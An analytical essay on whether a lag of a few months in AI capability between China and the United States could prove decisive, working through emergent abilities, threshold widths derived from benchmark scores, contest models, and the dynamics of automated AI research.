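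The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, by Sam Roggeveen, quotes the writer Dan Wang, who accepts that China is behind, "but not by years". Wang concludes that unless the advantage from superintelligence is "decisive immediately", the United States will lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. A lead of a few months in AI would likewise be worth more to a country already fighting a major war.

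Epoch AI's figures show the frontier rising faster since January than before, which contradicts the plateau that some scepticism relies on. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cited such a plateau in February to argue for relaxing chip controls. Its framing came from Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who had asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for an extended period. AI could also keep improving quickly but bring its strategic benefits a little at a time, as The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* assumes when it describes AI as continuous, with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". Or it could bring most of them gradually and a few suddenly.

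### Capabilities that advance unevenly

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* supports the view that the importance of a small deficit depends on the task. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse. A hospital must buy products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators to benefit from AI, but someone who wants to attack the hospital doesn't have to do any of this. The harm then depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about preparation, but their argument for this is different from their argument about the economy.

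Four authors at OpenAI set out the possibilities more formally. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, describe two limiting cases and one between them:

- **Gentle improvement.** AI gets steadily better as developers spend more on it. Pruet and colleagues connect this case with Narayanan and Kapoor.
- **Abrupt improvement.** AI jumps in capability at certain levels of spending, so that a small lead in reaching one of them could be decisive.
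- **"Spiky" AI.** AI has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas. Their example is the rapid improvement of models in cybersecurity.

To show why it matters how AI's benefits arrive, Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. The weaker nation could try to cripple the leader's programme. If the benefits arrive gradually, it loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive abruptly, waiting may be worse. The example leaves out benefits that arrive unevenly across tasks, but the same reasoning extends to them. The weaker nation's choice would depend on which task the advance affects, because a sudden advance in finding submarines could threaten a nuclear power's survival, while an equally sudden one in translating documents would not.

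The paper's main example of an abrupt change is military planning, where a side that looks further ahead than its opponent could set traps the opponent cannot see. This argument is theoretical and concerns a particular kind of task, and it does not support the idea that AI as a whole will advance abruptly.

Pruet and colleagues also observe that improvements in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to arrive together. If this continues, they write, the group that reaches one threshold first will reach many first. This could be true even if AI is spiky, because a model can be much better at hacking than at logistics while its developer leads in both. The general lag would then predict fairly well who will cross each threshold first, though the importance of being first would still vary by task.

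In some tasks, it may hardly matter who gains a capability first. A speaker in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a 2026 discussion from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, argued that Chinese models become a concern once they reach certain levels of absolute capability, even if they stay six to nine months behind. A model able to shut down a power grid is dangerous whether or not a rival had a similar one half a year earlier. In that case, the lag helps the leader by giving it time to repair its own defences.

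A follower might also block a capability that it cannot match, for instance by disconnecting important systems from the internet. Wu Jialin's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that resisting domination usually takes less time than achieving it. If so, even a sharp threshold for attack may not give the leader a decisive advantage, because the follower only has to reach a lower threshold for defence. But this helps only a country that sees the danger in time and knows what to protect.

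### Where the three views part

In *The Race to What?*, a September 2026 reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asked what it means to lead in AI: in which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. He also asked how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. The three views differ on four points.

| Point in dispute | A small deficit can be decisive | Small deficits stay small | It depends on the task |
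|---|---|---|---|
| Do results change suddenly as models improve? | Yes, at least on the way to superintelligence | No, advantages accumulate step by step | In some tasks |
| Does AI research have a critical point, beyond which progress feeds on itself? | Probably, and the leader pulls away | Doubtful, or obstacles outside AI limit its effects | Possibly, and it would be the most important spike |
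| Are cyber or military outcomes all-or-nothing? | They can be, even against nuclear powers | Seldom, and nuclear deterrence probably survives | It varies with the target and its defences |
| Can the leader use its lead in time? | Yes, within months | Usually not, because adoption is slow and rivals copy | Sooner for hacking than for re-equipping an army |

Whether a small deficit matters in AI research affects whether it matters in other fields. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible "phase change" after which the leader could maintain its advantage indefinitely. If automated research brought about such a change, a lead in research would probably spread to cyber and military work, and the view that a deficit's importance depends on the task would become hard to distinguish from the view that a few months can decide the contest. Without such a change, the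 strategic importance of a general lag of six or seven months would differ from field to field.

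## How smooth progress can produce all-or-nothing results

A lag of months could prevent a follower from achieving a class of outcomes if there is either an ability threshold, where skill itself jumps, or an outcome threshold, where results jump even though skill improves smoothly. Researchers have looked for jumps in skill for years and found few large ones. Jumps in results are much easier to produce, and simple formulas can roughly estimate how many months they take.

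### Do the skills of models jump?

This debate usually relies on a 2022 definition from Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability *emergent* if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. They listed 137 such abilities. Typically, models do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, and then they improve rapidly. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe another 2022 study, which tested models on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

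Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Some tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. When p rises from 70% to 95%, the score rises from 24% to 81%. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement of GPT-3 models at arithmetic looked smooth. They also found that most of the apparent jumps in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, came from multiple-choice questions or tests that demanded an exact match.

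Berti and colleagues think this reply goes too far. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724, partial-credit scoring gives it most of the marks because just one digit is wrong, even though the answer is off by 7,000. Some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues studied, including modular arithmetic and translation from French, showed a jump even with partial credit. Berti and colleagues also think Schaeffer and colleagues set too high a threshold for what counts as a jump. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would have fallen far short of it.

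This dispute matters more for forecasting than for strategy. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from a nearly correct one, so a jump in the all-or-nothing score is a jump in usefulness. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, many apparent thresholds in ability are really thresholds in outcomes, which can shut out a follower just as effectively.

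More recent work suggests that luck plays a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of each size that differed only in their random starting state and the order of their training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size, but researchers usually train only one model of each size, and doing so here could have shown a sudden jump.

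Qwen2.5, a family of language models developed in China, showed a similar split. Researchers partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they had not learned the answer format, while others scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or more. Much of this jump therefore came from learning the answer format rather than from differences in what the models knew.

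If frontier models behave the same way, two rivals with equal resources could land on opposite sides of a jump by chance. The unlucky one could train its model again, but retraining a frontier model is very expensive. However, the models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and training dozens of copies of a frontier model to test the idea would be far too expensive.

Two other studies that Berti and colleagues describe seem to conflict. Sun and Wang compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Gu and colleagues trained models on a large body of web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, they learned quickly. Both findings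 could be correct, because a comparison of thousands of models with different designs and training data would blur jumps that happen at a different point in each, while a controlled experiment on one kind of knowledge would reveal them.

Progress that is hard to predict is not necessarily sudden. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement with scale on only 18. The other 28 included some breakthroughs, some tasks on which larger models did worse, and some with noisy results or no trend. Better methods can make progress somewhat more predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a system that uses a model's earlier results to predict its later accuracy. Across 66 tasks, its average error was about 2%, compared with 3.6% for the usual S-shaped curve.

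A developer can probably make such forecasts more accurately for its own models than for a rival's. According to the review of earlier work in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), researchers can often predict accuracy from computing power when they control how the models are trained, but forecasts for particular tasks are much noisier when they don't. A leader might therefore foresee a threshold in its own work without knowing how close the follower is to it.

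### What the rarity of large jumps implies

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues assume what they call *approximate continuity*, meaning that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. They do not expect it to rise smoothly over time, because AI that does AI research could greatly increase research effort within a few months.

Part of their argument is that when thousands of people try to improve something, they split it into many smaller problems. If all of these have to be solved, progress is still limited by the others after a breakthrough on one. If solving any one of them helps, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and one breakthrough adds only a little. This reasoning applies much better to general capability than to a single skill such as finding software flaws.

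They also cite a study that predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. A second study they cite extrapolated scores on two broad benchmarks through a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. An error that large could hide a change that matters to a state.

Shah and colleagues accept that individual skills sometimes jump. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, helps only models above a certain size. But they found that most reported jumps were smaller than 50 percentage points, and that very few took a model from chance to above 90%. Their two examples are GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen to trip up language models. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold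 or larger increase in computing power. They conclude that threshold effects exist but will probably have little impact on overall progress.

This is reassuring for a safety team, because tests on each new model should give some warning about the next. It is less reassuring for a follower, because a lag of six or seven months can include several new models. Shah and colleagues ask whether a model can go from incapable to reliable in one step of scaling. If success at a task rose from 10% to 40%, 70% and then 90% over four models released within six months, they would not count it as a jump. But for a time, a rival seven months behind would still be unable to do reliably what the leader could.

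They also point out that a new way of using existing models could suddenly make them more capable without further training. A follower could apply such a technique as easily as the leader if it became public, but the deficit would grow at once if the leader kept it secret.

Shah and colleagues also rely on a survey of technological history by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the previous rate. They called a jump large if it was equal to at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

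Ten events produced a large and robust jump, and 32% of the trends contained at least one. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. The two AI trends they examined, chess and image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years' progress. Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. By analogy, a particular AI skill might be more likely to jump than AI as a whole.

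Some of the largest jumps came from steady progress towards a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic as an example. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour but could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then became faster and flew further, but ships kept the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until an aeroplane could fly the whole way. In 1919 one flew the roughly 1,600 miles at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner.

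Intercontinental missiles had a similar effect. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is travelling extremely fast when its engines shut off. The first one to do so therefore had to break the speed record by a wide margin. It cut the time to carry a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace notes that someone who followed the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this.

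But a very large jump does not necessarily give one country a long monopoly. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957. AI Impacts counts that missile as about 500 years of progress in the speed of delivering weapons, yet the United States first launched its own, the Atlas, the same year and was only months behind in testing.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what is measured. Over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. But they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, so a graph of cost might show no jump.

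AI Impacts' survey excluded any jump worth less than ten years of progress. Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, so a jump far too small for the survey could still be larger than the lag. The survey is evidence that enormous jumps are uncommon, but it did not measure how often a threshold is narrower than six months of progress.

Grace also found that jumps often coincided with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Recent progress in general AI capability has sped up, but without a jump. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, more than twice as fast as for non-reasoning models. scaling01 sees that change of pace, and perhaps another in November 2025, as the only breaks in the trend over about five years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, shows that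 the method can detect such accelerations.

### Long tasks in which every step must succeed

Results can jump even if skill does not. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a failure at any step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

P = pⁿ.

On a 30-step task, a model that succeeds at 98% of steps finishes 55% of the time, and one that succeeds at 90% finishes 4% of the time. A test of single steps would show a modest difference between them, but the first model finishes the task 13 times as often. The formula is the same as for four-digit sums, with steps in place of digits. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) measured a gap like this in a simulated network attack of 32 steps. A Chinese model got through 17 steps on average and finished one attempt in ten, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven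 in ten.

In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues studied this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the necessary plan and knowledge, so the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. They point out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task that a model finishes. If accuracy per step is a constant p, a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%.

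In the experiments, accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer helped. The simple formula assumes constant accuracy, so it overestimates the performance of a model whose errors lead to more errors.

Assuming that one failed step ends the task underestimates a model that can detect the failure and retry. If each step allows two independent attempts, 90% accuracy per step becomes 99%, and the chance of finishing 30 steps rises from 4% to 74%. A model with 98% accuracy would finish 99% of the time. Recovering from mistakes could therefore help a follower more than getting slightly better at each step.

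If recovery is partly a separate skill, a follower could trail by more months on long tasks than on short ones. Clark (2026) gives some evidence of this in *Import AI 465*, reporting that Britain's AI Security Institute found a Chinese model 4.3 months behind on narrow cyber tasks but almost seven months behind on a long attack. If the long attack had required only the skills used in the narrow tasks, the lag should have been about the same on both, because an American model that matched the Chinese one on each step would also have matched it on the whole attack. But this is a single comparison, and the measured lag depends on when companies released their models.

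Repeating the whole task also helps. If both sides can attempt the 30 steps 20 times, and each attempt is independent, the weaker side's chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.042)²⁰ ≈ 58%.

The stronger side is almost certain to succeed. This matters when a failed attempt has little consequence, as when a model searches for a proof or tries to break into a system that nobody is watching. If the first failure alerts a defender who then closes the way in, the chances of success remain 55% for the stronger side and 4% for the weaker. In an intermediate case, both sides can try as often as they like, but the defender notices half of all failures and then shuts the attacker out. The stronger side succeeds 71% of the time and the weaker side 8%. A watchful defender therefore preserves most of the gap between the two sides.

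### How many months wide is a threshold?

To express a threshold in months, we need to know how fast models progress on a scale of skill. On CAISI's scale, for example, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 90% of the time has odds of 9. A model 400 points lower has odds of 0.9, or a 47% chance of success.

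The same deficit has very different effects on different tasks. A follower 400 points behind the leader succeeds 9% of the time on tasks where the leader succeeds 50% of the time, but 91% of the time on tasks where the leader succeeds 99% of the time. A deficit therefore matters little on tasks that the leader mastered long ago.

To go from 10% to 90% success, a model's odds must rise from 1/9 to 9, which is a factor of 81. On CAISI's scale, this takes

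400 × log₁₀(81) ≈ 763 points.

On CAISI's scores, the American frontier took about eight months to gain the 460 points that separate GPT-5.5 from DeepSeek V4, a rough rate of 57 points a month, or 690 a year. At this pace, the frontier would take about 13 months to cross the threshold for a single task.

An estimate from two scores is crude. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, gives more values, read approximately from CAISI's chart. The best Chinese score rose from about 150 in January 2025 to about 800 with DeepSeek V4, or about 43 points a month, and American scores rose at a similar rate. At that pace, the threshold would be almost 18 months wide. These values are one reader's estimates from a graph, but they suggest that 13 months is not an overestimate.

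Both widths are greater than the six to eight months by which Chinese models trail, so the threshold for a single task is gradual. A follower that far behind is at a serious disadvantage but can still succeed. At the faster pace, when the leader solves a task 90% of the time, a follower six months behind solves it 55% of the time, and one eight months behind solves it 39% of the time.

The 763-point width follows from CAISI's formula, which gives every task the same S-shaped curve, rather than from observing models improve at one task. Real tasks could have steeper or flatter curves. Epoch AI's index allows for this by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark. The slope, as scaling01 explains, measures how sensitive the score is to a change in capability.

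The average score on a benchmark usually rises more gradually as models improve than the success rate on a single task does. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 scored 46%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were therefore 4.4 times as high, whereas the 460-point gap between the models implies a factor of 14 on any one task. The factor is probably smaller on the benchmark because it mixes easy and hard tasks, which models master at different times. If this slope held throughout, the average score would take almost two years to go from 10% to 90%. In much of the economy, a country similarly benefits a little from every task its models complete, so it would lose only part of the benefit if it lagged by six months.

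A goal that depends on one long task is different. The next table applies CAISI's formula to each step of such a task, assuming that the steps are equally hard and that every attempt is independent. It uses the faster pace of 57 points a month.

| Goal | Accuracy per step for 10% success | Accuracy per step for 90% success | Width in points | Width in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, one try | 10% | 90% | 763 | 13 |
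| One step, 20 tries | 0.5% | 10.9% | 545 | 9 |
| 30 steps, one try | 92.6% | 99.6% | 542 | 9 |
| 30 steps, 20 tries | 83.9% | 92.9% | 159 | 3 |

Requiring 30 steps makes the goal much harder and narrows the threshold from 13 months to 9. Longer tasks are harder still, but their thresholds are hardly any narrower. Even with thousands of steps, the threshold would be about 536 points wide. For rivals six to eight months apart, the threshold for a long task with one try is still graded, because the gap between them is slightly smaller than the threshold's width. If the follower needs 11 months to reach the leader's present level, as scaling01 projects for Mythos Preview, the gap exceeds that width and the threshold is sharp.

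The last row shows the effect of allowing 20 tries when failure has few consequences. The extra tries lower the threshold, so both sides can reach the goal with less skill, but surprisingly they also narrow it to about three months. They help the model with 90% accuracy per step, while a model with 80% accuracy would still succeed only about 2% of the time. Retries can therefore save a follower just below the old threshold, but one below the new threshold can still be shut out.

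The width of three months is probably too small, because real attempts are not independent. A model that fails because it does not know a technique will probably fail again for the same reason. If every failure were like this, 20 tries would succeed no more often than one, and the width would return to nine months. Unequal steps also widen the threshold. If one very hard step causes almost all the failures, the task behaves like a single step, and the width is 13 months for a single try.

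Under these assumptions, the threshold for a long task could be from 3 to 13 months wide, and the lag between China and the United States falls within that range. Whether the threshold is sharp depends on details such as how often an attacker can try and whether its failures have a common cause. Faster AI progress would shrink all these widths.

### When the opponent also improves

CAISI's formula compares a model with a fixed task. In a conflict, the task is to beat an opponent who is also getting better. Economists describe this with a *contest success function*, which converts each side's strength into a chance of winning. In a common version, which Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1989, a side with strength a beats a side with strength b with probability

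aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive superiority is. If m is zero, strength makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. A side that is 10% stronger than its opponent wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 62% when m is 5, and 87% when m is 20.

The formula also gives the width of the threshold in a contest. When m is 1, a side must become 81 times stronger relative to its opponent to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning. When m is 5, it must become 2.4 times stronger, and when m is 20, a 25% increase is enough. Someone who thinks a small deficit in AI can decide a war is, in effect, claiming that m is large.

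In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AI systems to play Hex, a two-player game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. He found that a system with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time, which matches the formula's result when m is 1. Jones noted that the outcome resembled a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins.

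When m is 1, a player needs nine times its opponent's computing power to win nine games in ten, and a 10% advantage barely improves its chances. This supports the view that small deficits stay small, but only in Hex, a simple game in which both players see the whole board and take turns, so neither can surprise the other or strike first.

The value of m also depends on how we measure strength. If strength means a model's odds on CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is about 14 times as strong as DeepSeek V4 and would win 93% of contests with m at 1. But CAISI measured how often the models solve coding, science and mathematics problems, and the ratio may be different in a battle. Raising m has the same effect on the formula as using a measure of strength that exaggerates differences, so a value of m found by measuring strength in computing power cannot simply be applied to test scores.

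A small advantage in each battle can make a side much more likely to win a campaign of many battles. Suppose a side with a 10% advantage wins about 52.4% of battles, and the battles are independent and count equally. That side wins a majority of 101 battles about 68% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 battles about 93% of the time. The probability rises because luck tends to average out over more battles, while the stronger side keeps its advantage in each one.

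This works less well if the engagements share a cause of failure, such as a bad plan or a faulty weapon, because one problem then affects many of them at once. It also applies only when winning a majority of engagements is enough. A strike that must destroy all of an opponent's missiles is more like the 30-step task, in which a single failure ruins the result.

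## Automated AI research: is there a critical point?

All these widths take the pace of AI progress as given, but AI that does AI research could change it. A better model would do better research, which would produce a still better model. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, cites economic models in which this feedback compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. If the feedback takes off only at a definite point, even a very small deficit could be decisive, because a country just short of that point would continue at the ordinary pace while its rival pulled away.

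### A nuclear pile above and below the critical point

The best-known description of such a point is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he compared self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, every chain reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. With its 57th layer, Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought AI might behave similarly. Two systems may look almost identical, but self-improvement takes off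 only in the one where each improvement leads to an average of 1.0006 further improvements rather than 0.9994.

The difference takes many generations to show. After 1,000 generations, a reaction with k at 0.9994 has fallen to 55% of its starting level and one with k at 1.0006 has risen to 182%. After 10,000, the first has almost died out and the second is at 400 times its starting level. A generation in Fermi's pile lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so 10,000 of them took less than 20 minutes. A generation of AI improvement, in which researchers try an idea, train a model with it and put that model to work, takes weeks or months. At one generation a month, a process with k at 1.0006 would take 96 years to double.

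A pile just below the critical point still greatly multiplies the neutrons it receives from outside. If k is 0.9994, each one starts a chain of about 1,700 neutrons before dying out. In AI research, the outside source is the human researchers. A follower whose AI fell slightly short of sustaining its own improvement would still gain a great deal from each of its researchers' ideas.

### What r measures

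Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the argument more precise in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They imagine that AI does all the research on AI software, meaning algorithms and training methods, while the supply of chips stays fixed. Their parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

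The critical value of r is 1. At that value, doubling the total effort doubles the quality of the software, which then does research twice as fast, so the next doubling of effort takes as long as the last. If r is 1.1, each doubling of effort takes about 7% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Software still improves when r is below 1, but by a smaller percentage each year.

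Nobody has yet observed r for AI that does its own research, so the estimates come from records of human research. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented. Davidson's estimate for image-recognition software is about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research as a whole, with 1.2 in the middle. Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale gives a 58% chance that r exceeds 1. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that the feedback would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

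A serious weakness of these estimates is that researchers also had more and more computing power for experiments over the same decades, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from that. If so, r would be lower for AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips. It should also fall as the easiest improvements run out.

### How quickly rivals separate

A simplified model shows how sharp the critical point is:

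dA/dt = g₀Aʳ

A is the level of AI software, which starts at 1, t is time in years, and g₀ is the initial pace, set at 3 a year. On Eth and Davidson's definition, the exponent should be 2 − 1/r, but this is almost the same near the critical point (when r is 1.1, it gives 1.09). The last column gives the extra time the side with r = 0.9 needs to reach the level of the side with r = 1.1.

| Time since start | A if r = 0.9 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.1 | Extra time needed |
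|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 1 month |
| 1 year | 14 | 20 | 35 | 5 months |
| 2 years | 110 | 403 | about 9,500 | 3 years |

After six months, the side above the critical point has software about 25% better than the side below it, and is one month ahead. After two years, the side below can no longer catch up. The critical point therefore creates a large gap between rivals only if the feedback runs for a year or more without hitting a ceiling. There must be some limit to how much better algorithms can get on the same chips. If software can become only 10 times better, the side below the critical point, with r at 0.9, reaches that limit two months after the other. The delay grows to nine months if software can become 100 times better, and to three years if it can become 10,000 times better.

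This example also assumes a fast starting pace. When r is 1, software becomes 20 times better each year. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms recently cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. At that pace, everything in the table would take nearly three times as long.

The table also gives the two sides different values of r, which probably exaggerates the importance of the critical point. Fermi could raise k by adding uranium, so a rival with a smaller pile would have had a lower k. But r mainly describes how hard it is to find improvements, and that should be much the same in China and the United States. A follower would therefore have about the same r as the leader but start later.

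Suppose the follower starts six months after the leader. After the leader has been running for a year, its software is 3.4 times as good as the follower's if r is 0.9, 4.5 times if r is 1, and 7 times if r is 1.1. A year later, the ratios are 2.7, 4.5 and 24. The proportional gap shrinks over time if r is below the critical point and widens if r is above it. In all three cases, the follower stays six months behind in time, so it reaches any ceiling six months after the leader.

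How far r is above 1 matters more than whether it is above 1. With Eth and Davidson's definition of r, software in the model becomes infinitely good after a finite time whenever r is above 1. In practice, progress would run into whatever limits exist. This takes 3.7 years if r is 1.1, two years at Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2, one year at 1.5, and six months at 3. So r would have to be near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for a leader to reach those limits before a follower six months behind had started.

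### The work that humans still do

In the model, AI does all the research, so full automation is a second candidate for a sharp threshold. If humans must still do a share h of the work at their old speed, research as a whole can speed up by a factor of at most 1/h, even if AI does the rest instantly (Amdahl's law). This limit is 10 if humans do 10% of the work, 20 if they do 5%, and 100 if they do 1%, and it disappears only when the human share falls to zero.

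Under these conditions, a small deficit would bring a large disadvantage. A leader whose humans do 1% of the work could go five times as fast as a follower whose humans do 5%, even though both countries would have automated nearly all of their tasks.

But the conditions are extreme, because they require AI to take no time at all over its share. If AI works s times as fast as people, the speed-up is

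1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If s is 20, the follower in this example works about 10 times as fast as an unaided laboratory, the leader 17 times, and a fully automated laboratory 20 times. The leader's advantage over the follower shrinks from a factor of 5 to 1.6, and speed does not jump when automation reaches 100%. Full automation is a sharp threshold only if AI is already vastly faster than people at the rest of the work.

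The cap already assumes that researchers will move to whatever work AI cannot do. If ten researchers each spent a tenth of their time choosing experiments, and AI takes over everything else, all ten can choose experiments full-time, which is ten times as much as before. A laboratory might gain less than this factor of 10, since a superb programmer may be a poor judge of which experiment to run. To exceed the cap, it would have to hire more good judges, let AI help with the judging, or use less judgement per experiment, for example by trying every plausible idea instead of picking the best one. The last option uses a great deal of computing power.

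Anthropic makes a version of this reply in *When AI builds itself*. The company argues that if people spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small fraction of the work, each of them steers far more research than before. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

Anthropic has some evidence that the human share will shrink further. It chose 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models to propose the next step, showing them only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better step. It preferred the model's proposal 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. This rise suggests that models'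 judgement is improving gradually, like their other skills. The results do not show that models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose only moments when people had gone wrong.

### Computing power sets its own cap

Even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait for its experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that technical staff reported being about four times as productive with the model as without AI. Anthropic calculated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes computing power. It thought that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

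If the pace of progress is roughly proportional to researchers' output raised to a fixed power, and a 40-fold gain in output doubles the pace, that power is about 0.19. The fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and a hundredfold gain about 2.4 times as fast. On this assumption, the last few per cent of automation would speed up progress far less than Amdahl's law allows. The feedback would also be much weaker, so r would have to exceed about 5 for progress to accelerate.

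Better software can loosen this limit by letting a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing power a test needs, the laboratory can run twice as many tests. If the computing power needed for experiments fell as quickly as software improved, the critical value of r would return to 1. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a company that wants to build a larger model than its last one still has to run some very large tests. The critical value is probably between 1 and 5, but nobody knows where in that range.

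Researchers seem to value computing power highly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the best coding agents. Losing 30% of the computing power therefore seemed about as bad to them as losing 40% of the staff.

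For a follower with fewer chips, the limit that computing power places on research speed could matter more than a delay of several months. A country that automates its research half a year late eventually gets the same speed-up, but a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power has a lower maximum research speed for as long as the shortage lasts.

### What AI does in the laboratories now

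The best evidence on how suddenly AI takes over research comes from the companies trying to automate it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. People still chose the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning accounted for a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and limit future progress.

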